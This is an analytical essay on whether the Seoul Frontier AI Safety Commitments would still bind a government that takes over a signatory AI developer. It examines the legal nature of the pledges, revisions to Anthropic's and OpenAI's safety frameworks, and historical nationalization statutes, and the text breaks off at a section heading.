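# Whether corporate AI safety pledges bind a state that takes over the company

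## The Seoul commitments and the ways a state can take over a signatory

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen developers made them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and four more have joined since. Each developer promised to say in advance what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

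Suppose that OpenAI, one of the original sixteen signatories, trains a model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Its safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, so the company shelves the model, as it promised it would. Some months later, the US government takes over the company and wants the model for its own purposes. Does the promise, which the government never made, still stop anyone from using the model? One possible answer is that a new owner takes on all of a company's promises, so the pledge now binds the state. That answer combines several claims, which need separate treatment because some could be true while others are false.

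### How the commitments came about

Governments had been collecting promises from AI companies for about a year before Seoul. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from American developers, the G7 countries drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct, and Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* treats the Seoul commitments as part of this series. Eight of the sixteen companies that signed them had already agreed at Bletchley to "deepen" access to their future models before release.

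Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up summit, and the UK government announced the commitments on the summit's opening day. In its press release, it emphasized that the companies came from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. Although the two governments announced the commitments, only the companies made any in the text.

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the first sixteen organisations that agreed to the Seoul commitments (the signatories). Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. In February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported four additions: Nvidia and Magic from the United States,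 and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. That makes twenty signatories, eleven of them American, in six countries.

### What a signatory promises

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. They obliged the first signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework sets out how a signatory will assess and limit severe risks from its models; OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

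Most of the substance falls under the first outcome, which concerns finding and managing risks. Signatories are to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (paragraph I). They are to set risk thresholds and monitor how close a model is to them (II), explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III), and say what they will do if a model reaches or passes one (IV). Paragraph IV also contains the promise in the OpenAI example that, in the extreme case, a signatory will neither develop nor deploy the model. Under paragraph V, signatories are to keep investing in all of this.

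The second outcome is accountability. Signatories are to follow the first five paragraphs and give specific people the responsibility and resources to do so (VI). The third outcome is transparency. Signatories are to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society (VII). They are also to explain what part outsiders play in checking them (VIII).

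Under the Seoul commitments, a threshold is the level of severe risk that a signatory has said it would treat as intolerable unless mitigated. Each company sets its own thresholds and can define them by a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Two companies can therefore keep the same promise but stop at different points, and a state that took over both would find two sets of thresholds.

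The Seoul commitments define a signatory's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and always treat that government as an outsider to the company. Under the commitments, signatories should consider its evaluations when they assess risk, seek its input on thresholds where appropriate, and share with it details too sensitive to publish. If the home government took over the company, this arrangement would lose much of its point, because the company would be consulting its own controller. If a foreign state took over the company, the home government would still be an outsider, at least while the headquarters stayed in the same country, because the definition depends on location, not ownership.

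### The forms a takeover can take

"Takeover" here means any step that gives a state control of a developer, with or without ownership. States have long used the main forms of takeover in other industries.

- Minority stake: the state gets some of the shares and private owners keep the rest. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the Miami Herald put at up to 10%, is the example that American politicians now cite. A holding of that size amounts to a takeover only if it brings control with it, for instance through special voting rights.
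- Share takeover: the state acquires the shares and the company continues as the same legal person. Britain did this with the failing bank Northern Rock in February 2008.
- Business transfer: assets and staff move to a public body, and the old company stays behind as a shell or dissolves. Britain's coal mines passed in this way from private companies to the National Coal Board in January 1947.
- Operational control: the government directs the business without owning it. President Wilson's administration ran the American railroads from December 1917 to March 1920 while their shareholders remained the owners.
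- Temporary administration: the state puts its own administrator in charge for a limited period. Germany did this in September 2022 with the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, which kept its title to them.

Nationalization, in the strict sense, covers only the cases in which ownership passes to the state, so a share takeover or a business transfer.

What happens to the pledge depends on how the state takes over the company. After a share takeover of OpenAI, the company that signed in Seoul would still exist and would presumably keep whatever obligations it had. After a business transfer, the researchers and models would move to a public body that had never signed the pledge. Under operational control or temporary administration, the signatory still exists and keeps its owners, but somebody else decides what it deploys. A minority stake might change nothing formally while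 giving the state a reason to care about the share price. A single yes-or-no answer on whether the pledge binds is therefore likely to be wrong for at least one of these cases.

### How live the question is

No government has announced a plan to nationalize any of the large American signatories, but partial public ownership of these companies has been a mainstream political proposal in Washington since June 2026.

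Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most far-reaching version, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on 18 June as S. 4825. It would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call (2026) gives the cut-off as $200 million in annual sales. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use the votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The President would nominate the members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the stock and its votes, the government would be close to a share takeover. Sanders said that Americans must be able to slow the technology down, so in this version the state is meant to be more cautious than the companies.

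The bill's prospects are poor. Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors when it was introduced, and Roll Call called it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. As of mid-August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

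President Trump's version is vaguer. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that on 5 June Trump said the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of making the public a partner "a beautiful thing". Two weeks later the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Fortune, citing the news site Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity towards Trump Accounts, the government's savings scheme for children.

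OpenAI seems to have welcomed the idea of a government stake. On 2 July the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same. Reuters, whose account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), could not immediately verify the report. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration had held no such talks.

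In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump said no when asked about nationalizing the leading AI developers. Asked about taking shares in them, as the government had with Intel, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 1 November, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, still described the stakes as under consideration. At the start of November 2026, then, the Trump and OpenAI ideas were still proposals and no deal had been made. Full nationalization was more remote than either.

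### Control by smaller steps

A state may gain control of an AI company without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the American government could gain control in stages, with outright seizure coming last, if at all. The government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. After that, it draws the companies into classified development and makes them dependent on defence contracts that come with priority access to chips and power. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis. According to the article, the earlier stages, which it calls "soft nationalization", have begun.

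The US government has put pressure on AI companies without buying shares in them. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals, and the company suspended access to the models. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Earlier, in a dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a treatment Axios (2026) described as typically reserved for foreign adversaries.

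However, the government lifted its curbs on Anthropic's models at the end of June, and an executive order that month rejected licensing for new models and set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access before release. The Cairo Review article also argues that Washington would rather avoid a direct takeover, partly because it would owe compensation and face constitutional questions. For China, home to three signatories, the article predicts "state steering" rather than seizure, because Beijing already has many other ways to direct a company and a seizure could drive off researchers it needs. This kind of forecast is hard to test, but the events of June fit it better than they fit a sudden takeover.

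If control does arrive this way, the OpenAI example becomes harder. There would be no date on which the company changed hands and no document a lawyer could check to see what happened to the pledge. The company would remain the signatory and keep its safety framework on its website, while officials increasingly decided what it released. The June measures restricted releases, but a government with the same influence could instead press for a release that the company's own thresholds ruled out.

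One of the article's four triggers for tighter state control is a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, especially if the developer itself admits that general release would be unsafe. (The others are a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.) The article's early example is Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos from the general public and give it only to selected organisations. The article does not connect this trigger to the Seoul commitments, but a signatory that keeps its promise under paragraph IV may have to make just such an admission. Keeping the pledge could therefore contribute to a state takeover, which would put the pledge itself in doubt.

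### Objections to state ownership

Critics of public ownership mostly worry about things other than safety pledges. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) places the proposals in a long series of calls for central management that have come with every major technology. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the Sanders bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The American Action Forum argues that government representatives who share an agenda and vote in every large AI company could end up coordinating firms that should compete. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes that way, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

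The most relevant objection starts from a calculation in Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), in which a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion. Even a small shareholding therefore gives the government a financial reason to want the company to grow. A promise to hold back a finished model costs money, and a government with shares would bear part of that cost. Sanders instead expects public owners to use their votes to restrain the companies. Which view is right probably depends on who casts the votes and what they are supposed to do with the proceeds, and neither is settled in Trump's version.

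### Five premises

The claim that a pledge binds the state after a takeover rests on five premises:

1. The signature created an obligation, and was more than a statement of what the company intended to do.
2. The obligation survives the takeover, whichever form the takeover has.
3. The obligation becomes the state's own. A company in state hands might still owe something that the state itself does not.
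4. Someone can enforce it. A duty can exist without this, but its performance then depends on the goodwill of the government that holds the model.
5. A government body can perform the promise, and would. A ministry or an armed service may have orders, secrecy rules or rivals abroad that leave it unable or unwilling to stop at a threshold that a private company once chose.

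## What a company promises when it signs

A state that takes over OpenAI cannot inherit an obligation that OpenAI never had. Such an obligation could take four forms. A moral promise lets other people fairly expect its maker to keep it and blame the maker for breaking it, but gives them no claim in court. A political commitment is a public undertaking whose maker answers for it through reputation and diplomacy. Governments use such commitments to agree on something without a treaty, as thirty-five states did in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. A contract gives its parties rights they can enforce in court. A statutory duty is one that a legislature imposes, whether or not the company agreed to it.

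The Seoul commitments look most like a moral promise that companies made at a political event. They are not a statutory duty, because no legislature passed them, and the argument that they are a contract is weak, though not absurd.

### The wording

The strongest words are in the opening sentence and paragraph IV. In the text AGORA reproduces, the signatories "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and in the extreme case they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Lawyers use "undertake" for obligations in contracts and treaties. If the drafters had only wanted to describe the companies' plans, they could have written "intend", as they did elsewhere in paragraph IV for the processes that companies will follow at a threshold.

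However, the opening sentence also describes the promises as "voluntary commitments". This could mean only that nobody forced the companies to sign, which is true of almost every contract, or it could mean that keeping the promises is optional. The rest of the text fits better with promises that have no legal force, because it names no governing law, court or penalty. "As appropriate" qualifies several of the duties, including risk assessment during training, and the company apparently decides what is appropriate. The UK government lists the document on its website under "Guidance", which would be an unusual category for a contract.

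In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The news site Webindia123 called it "morally binding" (*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), a description that would also suit the Seoul commitments.

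### To whom the companies made the promise

Normally, the person who receives a promise can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. The Seoul text lists organisations that "have agreed to" the commitments, but it does not name anyone with whom they agreed.

The promise may have been made to the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's press release said the two had "secured commitment" from the companies. But a government can secure a promise for other people's benefit, and the text of the pledge gives the two governments no role beyond announcing it. Even if they were the recipients, the promise would not be a treaty. In the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case of 1952, which arose from Iran's nationalization of its oil industry, the International Court of Justice held that an agreement between a government and a foreign company was not a treaty.

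The other signatories are less likely to be the recipients of a company's promises. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, summarised the main promises as things that "each company" agreed to, and nothing in the text of the commitments makes the companies answerable to one another. The public is probably the best fit as recipient, since signatories owe it an account of how they carry out the commitments, but it is also the least able to go to court.

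After a takeover, it matters who the promise was made to. Suppose South Korea took over Naver. If Naver had made its promise to the South Korean government, the state would control the company that owed the promise and could also release the company from it. The government would have a much weaker claim to waive a promise Naver had made to the public.

### Whether there is a contract

If the British government sued Anthropic in London for releasing a model above the company's own threshold, it would first need to show that Anthropic had accepted an offer. The companies agreed to a common text, which might be enough. The lack of a named recipient would not necessarily defeat the claim, since English courts have enforced promises to the public at large. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a flu remedy had to pay the £100 it had promised to anyone who used the product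 and still caught influenza.

Britain would then have to show that Anthropic got something in return for its promise, which lawyers call consideration. Consideration seems to be missing here. No government promised the signatories a licence, a purchase or a delay in regulation. The companies' promises to one another could count, because one promise can be given in exchange for another, but the text does not make any company's promise conditional on anyone else's. The four later signatories also joined without giving the first sixteen anything new.

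Finally, the parties must have intended to create legal relations. English courts presume this intention in commercial dealings unless the evidence shows otherwise. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the House of Lords refused to enforce a business agreement as a contract because the parties had written that it was an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement. The Seoul text has no clause as plain as that, but a court would probably still find no such intention, because a statement of "voluntary commitments" at an intergovernmental summit is unlike an ordinary commercial deal.

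The answer might differ slightly elsewhere. American courts do not require proof that the parties intended to be legally bound, although a clear sign that they intended not to be can prevent a contract. French and South Korean law do not require consideration, so Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung could not rely on its absence, but they could still argue that they never meant to take on a legal obligation.

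### Whether anyone could sue because they relied on it

The doctrine of promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if the promisor received nothing in return. In the usual American version, the company must have made a promise that it should have expected someone to act on, that person must have acted on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The English version is narrower. It generally works as a defence for someone who already has a legal relationship with the promisor, and it does not create a new right to sue.

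The American version requires someone who relied on the pledge, and employees may come closest to meeting that requirement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the Seoul commitments could at least describe a loss. Governments that put off regulation because of the pledge could also claim to have relied on it, but they can still regulate whenever they like. Competitors could point to money they spent on safeguards because they believed everyone else would do the same.

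Anyone who claimed to have relied on the pledges would find it hard to argue that this was reasonable, because the signatories said in the text itself that their approaches might change. Even an employee who won such a claim might get only compensation, which would not stop the deployment of a dangerous model.

### The revision clause

The clause that causes this difficulty comes before the numbered paragraphs. It provides that, given the evolving state of the science, the signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach must tell the public and give its reasons.

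How much a company can change depends on what counts as an approach. On a narrow reading, a company may change its tests, its safeguards and perhaps its thresholds, but not its promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model that is too dangerous. On a wide reading, it may change that promise too, because the clause describes paragraph IV, among others, as an approach. Only the outcomes would then be permanent, and the outcome on risk merely requires organisations to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

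The wording favours the wide reading, but the narrow one fits the summit better, because the governments there presented the promise to hold back models as a main achievement. Under both readings, the clause neither requires anyone's consent to a change nor prohibits changes that weaken a promise.

### What companies have done with it

Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their safety frameworks since the Seoul summit. Anthropic keeps a public log of every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The table covers the main revisions of 2025 and 2026 and is based on that log, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

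| Revision | What changed | Published reason | Looser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define tests for the next risk level early | Capability thresholds do not come in neat levels | Partly |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Adds AI self-improvement as a category; removes persuasion; allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for severe harm; a rival's release can raise the risk that already exists | Partly |
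| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The few employees able to steal a model add little risk | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Makes the promise to hold back models depend on competitors | A developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones in front | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the trust that helps to choose its board more power over external reviews | None in the log | No |
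| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Shows full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely | Partly |

The companies nearly always gave reasons for their revisions, and the one revision they didn't explain tightened the framework. Several of the others loosened a promise, so the duty to explain has not stopped companies from lowering their standards, but it has at least made the changes easy to find.

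The insider revision narrowed Anthropic's security standard in the same month that the company first activated it. Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed work. That may well be right, but a company that can change a deadline after missing it is under a fairly weak obligation.

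### Anthropic's change of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the most important case because it changed the promise to stop. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not matched them. If a careless competitor is level with Anthropic, the company says it would "strongly consider pausing", but it does not promise to.

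Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. It also described the goals in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

That satisfies the duty to give reasons, but it may not keep the promise in paragraph IV, which has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could reply that it changed its thresholds rather than abandoning its promise, because signatories may define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, including what competitors have already released. The text can be read this way, but a company could then raise its threshold whenever a rival behaved badly.

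Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on other companies adopting something similar. This critic thought that Anthropic's power to revise details did not allow it to make an unconditional promise conditional. The narrow and wide readings of the Seoul clause reflect the same disagreement.

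### OpenAI and the Astra model

Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's 2025 framework with the company's earlier rule against releasing any model above "medium risk". The new framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

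The framework faced a harder test in August 2026. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities, the highest level, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September.

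OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and suspended many Astra workloads, while others continued under stricter security. Whether this was a halt depends on whether the new security rules counted as the safeguards that the framework required, and that was OpenAI's decision to make. A state that controlled OpenAI would have the same discretion.

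### Why a soft promise can still matter

The pledge still has some value. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company has an interest in saying so, but it did put the safeguards into effect. In November 2026 it went further than its framework required by delaying the training of its next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei described the company's measures as voluntary steps that it hoped "to formalize over time".

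These examples are less reassuring if a state takes over the company. Anthropic's managers chose to delay, and a government that replaced them would get the policy document without the people who had been willing to do more than it required.

Voluntary promises can also become legal requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now keeps a separate document for such requirements, its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Where a law of this kind applies, the company has a legal duty. That duty comes from the law, not from the pledge signed in Seoul, so what happens to it after a takeover depends on what the law provides for public bodies.

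### The most that a successor could inherit

A successor therefore inherits from the pledge itself, at most, a promise it may revise and a duty to explain the revision. In the case of the OpenAI model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the wide reading of the clause would let a government that took OpenAI's place raise the threshold, publish a statement that national security required the change, and use the model. On the narrow reading, the government would be breaking the promise to hold the model back, but probably not breaching a contract.

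Doing the same thing in secret would violate the clause on either reading. Paragraph VII's exceptions to publication do not cover the duty to announce a changed approach and give reasons.

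## What nationalization laws do with a company's existing obligations

Whether a company's obligations survive a takeover depends mainly on whether the state takes the company itself or only its business. If the state takes the company by acquiring its shares, the company keeps its obligations, even if the law authorizing the takeover doesn't mention them. If the French state acquired every share in Mistral AI, for example, Mistral AI would still owe its suppliers the same money on the same dates.

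In a business transfer, the public body takes on the old company's obligations only if the statute transfers them or the body later agrees to them. The statute's wording matters because some laws transfer certain contracts, while others transfer "liabilities" or "obligations" in general.

These laws were written to deal with coal deliveries, wages and mortgage debt, not safety pledges. Applying them to the Seoul commitments therefore takes some guesswork, especially because the commitments are probably not a contract.

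### British coal: certain contracts pass

The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* transferred Britain's coal mines and their equipment, free of any mortgage, to the National Coal Board, a new public corporation whose members the minister appointed. Section 7 and the Second Schedule set separate rules for contracts.

The Second Schedule of the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* transferred the terms of a mining company's contracts to the National Coal Board if the company had agreed to them in the course of, or for the purposes of, its coal business. From the date of the transfer, those terms applied "as if the Board had been a party to the contract". A factory that had ordered coal from a private colliery for delivery in February 1947 could therefore demand the coal from the Board on the agreed terms.

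The old company kept its loans, pensions and most patent licences, as well as bills for coal delivered before the transfer. The Board and the old company could also agree that the old company would keep a contract, although the other party to the contract could ask an arbitrator to overrule them.

Section 7 also let the Board reject contract terms that a company had agreed to or changed on or after 1 August 1945. The Board had twelve months to do so, and it had to believe that the term was not reasonably necessary for the business or that the company had accepted it "with unreasonable want of prudence". The other party could go to arbitration, though for employment terms it needed the minister's consent. If the rejection stood, the law treated the term as never having passed to the Board and released the old company from the liability too.

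The cut-off date fell a few days after Labour won a general election on a manifesto promising public ownership of the mines. The aim was presumably to catch owners who signed bad agreements once they expected someone else to honour them.

The Second Schedule requires a contract with parties, so it does not cover a public pledge that is not a contract. Under a law copied from the coal statute, such a pledge would stay with the old company.

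A signatory that feared this could turn its pledge into a contract, for example by promising an independent charity that it would never deploy a model above its threshold. The contract would pass to the public body if the company signed it early enough. If the company signed when a takeover was already expected, the public body could try to reject the contract under a clause like section 7. The company's lawyers would reply that a promise not to release a dangerous model is not imprudent, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

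Parliament required the Board to direct its policy towards the "safety, health and welfare" of its employees. That duty was new and came from the statute, so it would have applied even if no colliery owner had made a safety promise.

### British steel in 1949: the companies stay

The same Labour government nationalized steel by a different method. The *Iron and Steel Act 1949* (vLex, 1949) provided, according to its long title, for "the transfer to that Corporation of the securities of certain companies". The Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain, a new public body, gained the power to exercise all the rights that came with the shares.

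The steel companies carried on under their own names. The state took over the parent company of each group and left the structure beneath it unchanged. An official list in Hansard (1951) includes the United Steel Companies and Stewarts & Lloyds among those whose securities had passed to the Corporation. It also lists subsidiaries whose shares the Corporation did not take, because companies it now owned already held them.

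This is the simplest case for the Seoul commitments because nothing is transferred, so no one has to decide whether a pledge counts as a contract or a liability.

Any obligation would remain with the company, however, because the Corporation was a shareholder, and a shareholder does not normally owe what its company owes. The Corporation had general duties of its own, such as promoting an efficient supply of steel, but the statute made them unenforceable in court.

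A share takeover also preserves the pledge only if the state takes over the company that made it. Google signed the Seoul commitments, but much of its AI research happens at Google DeepMind, a subsidiary in London. If Britain took the subsidiary's shares, it would control researchers and perhaps models, but the signatory would still be a private American company. Even if the subsidiary had treated the pledge as its own policy, anyone trying to hold it to the pledge would have to show that Google had signed on its behalf.

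### British steel in 2026: a choice of methods

Britain's latest nationalization law, UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), allows the transfer of either a steel business's securities or, in the words of its long title, its "property, rights and liabilities". In July, the government used it to nationalize British Steel, whose Chinese owners, Fortune (2026) reported, had moved to shut its blast furnaces.

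The government chose a business transfer. The UK Parliament's *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the regulations took effect on 16 July, one day after the Act became law. They were still in force when Parliament's period for objecting ended on 26 October.

A Welsh minister, Adam Price, summarised the original bill clause by clause in Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026). The bill let the British minister transfer all or part of a steel company's property, rights and liabilities to a company that the government owned. The minister could therefore take the furnaces and leave some of the liabilities behind. The bill also contained stronger powers over contracts:

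- The minister could cancel a contract between the steel company and a third party, or change its terms, as long as the new arrangement included reasonable payment.
- The minister could stop other parties from ending their contracts because of the takeover.
- A court could make an order about a "detrimental transaction" that the company had entered into earlier, which might catch a contract signed to obstruct the takeover.

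The House of Lords amended the bill before it became law. A minister's account in Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* describes amendments on the cost of a takeover, the valuation of the company, and Parliament's scrutiny of the rules on continuity and enforcement.

The word "liabilities" probably does not cover the Seoul commitments, because lawyers use it for debts and duties that can be legally enforced. The bill's continuity provisions offer a better argument that the commitments would carry over. They let the regulations treat the new owner of the business as the same person as the old one, so that agreements, lawsuits and jobs do not lapse. If a law did this for an AI developer, the state-owned company would arguably count as the organisation that had signed in Seoul.

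A continuity rule, which stops contracts from lapsing when the state takes over a company, would carry the pledge over without making it stronger. The pledge would still be a moral promise rather than a legal duty, and the public company could revise it as the old one could. Whether the pledge carries over would also depend on the minister, who decides how far the rule goes.

Another clause in the bill let the minister rename both the old company and the one that received its business. A government could therefore give a signatory's name to a public company that was not legally a party to the pledge. Anyone who checked the list of signatories would see that name and might well assume that the pledge still applied.

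### France: obligations pass together

The French law of 8 April 1946 nationalized most of the country's electricity and gas industry. It created two public bodies, Électricité de France and Gaz de France, and transferred the private companies' businesses to them. Property, rights and obligations moved broadly as a package, whereas the British coal law picked out certain contract terms. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company on a similar basis in 1956.

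Of all the terms in these statutes, "obligations" is the most likely to cover the pledge. In French law it normally means a legal tie between a debtor and a creditor, which would exclude a purely moral promise. But the Civil Code also recognises obligations that arise when someone promises to perform a duty of conscience towards another person. French courts developed this idea mainly in family cases, such as when a man promised to support a relative whom he had no legal duty to support.

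A lawyer could argue that Mistral AI had a duty of conscience not to help people make biological weapons, and that signing in Seoul turned that duty into an obligation. The argument would probably fail, because the wording that counts against a contract also counts against this kind of obligation. Still, it gives a court an argument to consider, which the coal statute does not.

French employment law contains a closer parallel. If an employer makes a commitment to its staff on its own initiative, such as a yearly bonus that is not in their contracts, a buyer of the business generally has to honour it for the employees who transfer, but can end it after giving proper notice. A one-sided promise can therefore survive a business transfer, but like the Seoul pledge, it remains open to revision.

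In its next large wave of nationalizations, France took shares instead. The French Senate text of the government's 1981–82 bill named five industrial companies, including Saint-Gobain and Rhône-Poulenc, and transferred their shares to the state. As with British steel in 1949, the companies kept their obligations.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: new management with power to end contracts

In September 2008, the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Under that year's Housing and Economic Recovery Act, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became their conservator, running them with the aim of restoring them to health. Private investors kept their shares, so this was temporary administration.

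Govinfo's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* sets out the conservator's powers. On appointment, the agency takes over "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the company and of its shareholders, officers and directors, but the list does not include duties. The company keeps its own debts, and a separate provision requires the agency to pay valid obligations already due, as far as certain proceeds allow. A promise to hold back an AI model is not a debt that falls due, so neither provision would make the conservator responsible for it.

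The conservator can also end contracts. A federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows it to "disaffirm or repudiate any contract or lease" to which the company is a party. Under the statute, the conservator must decide, in its sole discretion, that the contract is burdensome and that ending it will help the orderly running of the company. It must act within a reasonable period after its appointment. The other party can claim compensation for direct losses but not for lost profits.

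If an AI developer had promised an outside laboratory the right to test every model before release, a conservator with this power could cancel the agreement, compensate the laboratory, and release a model without the laboratory's tests. Having to pay compensation would do little to deter a government that badly wanted the model.

The power to repudiate does not cover the Seoul commitments, because they are neither a contract nor a lease. Congress gave the conservator that power so it could escape duties that a court would otherwise enforce. No court would enforce the Seoul commitments, so the conservator can drop them using the directors' power to change company policy, which it already has.

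The statute also allows the conservator to act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". This phrase mattered in a long dispute over an agreement that replaced the companies' fixed dividends to the Treasury with variable ones tied to their net worth. In a Supreme Court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) cited a clause that bars courts from restraining the conservator's use of its powers. The Court ruled in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that this clause barred the shareholders' statutory claim. It reasoned that the agency could serve its own interests and, through them, the public's, even at the company's expense.

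A conservator of an AI developer with the same powers could decide that releasing a shelved model served the public, whatever the company's framework required. But under the statute, the agency does not take orders from any other federal agency when it acts as conservator, so a conservator could in principle refuse a request from the Pentagon. However, under *Collins* the President can dismiss the agency's director at will, so this independence is fairly weak.

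The 2008 law applies only to certain housing finance institutions, so Congress would have to pass a new one to put an AI developer into conservatorship.

### The same company under each law

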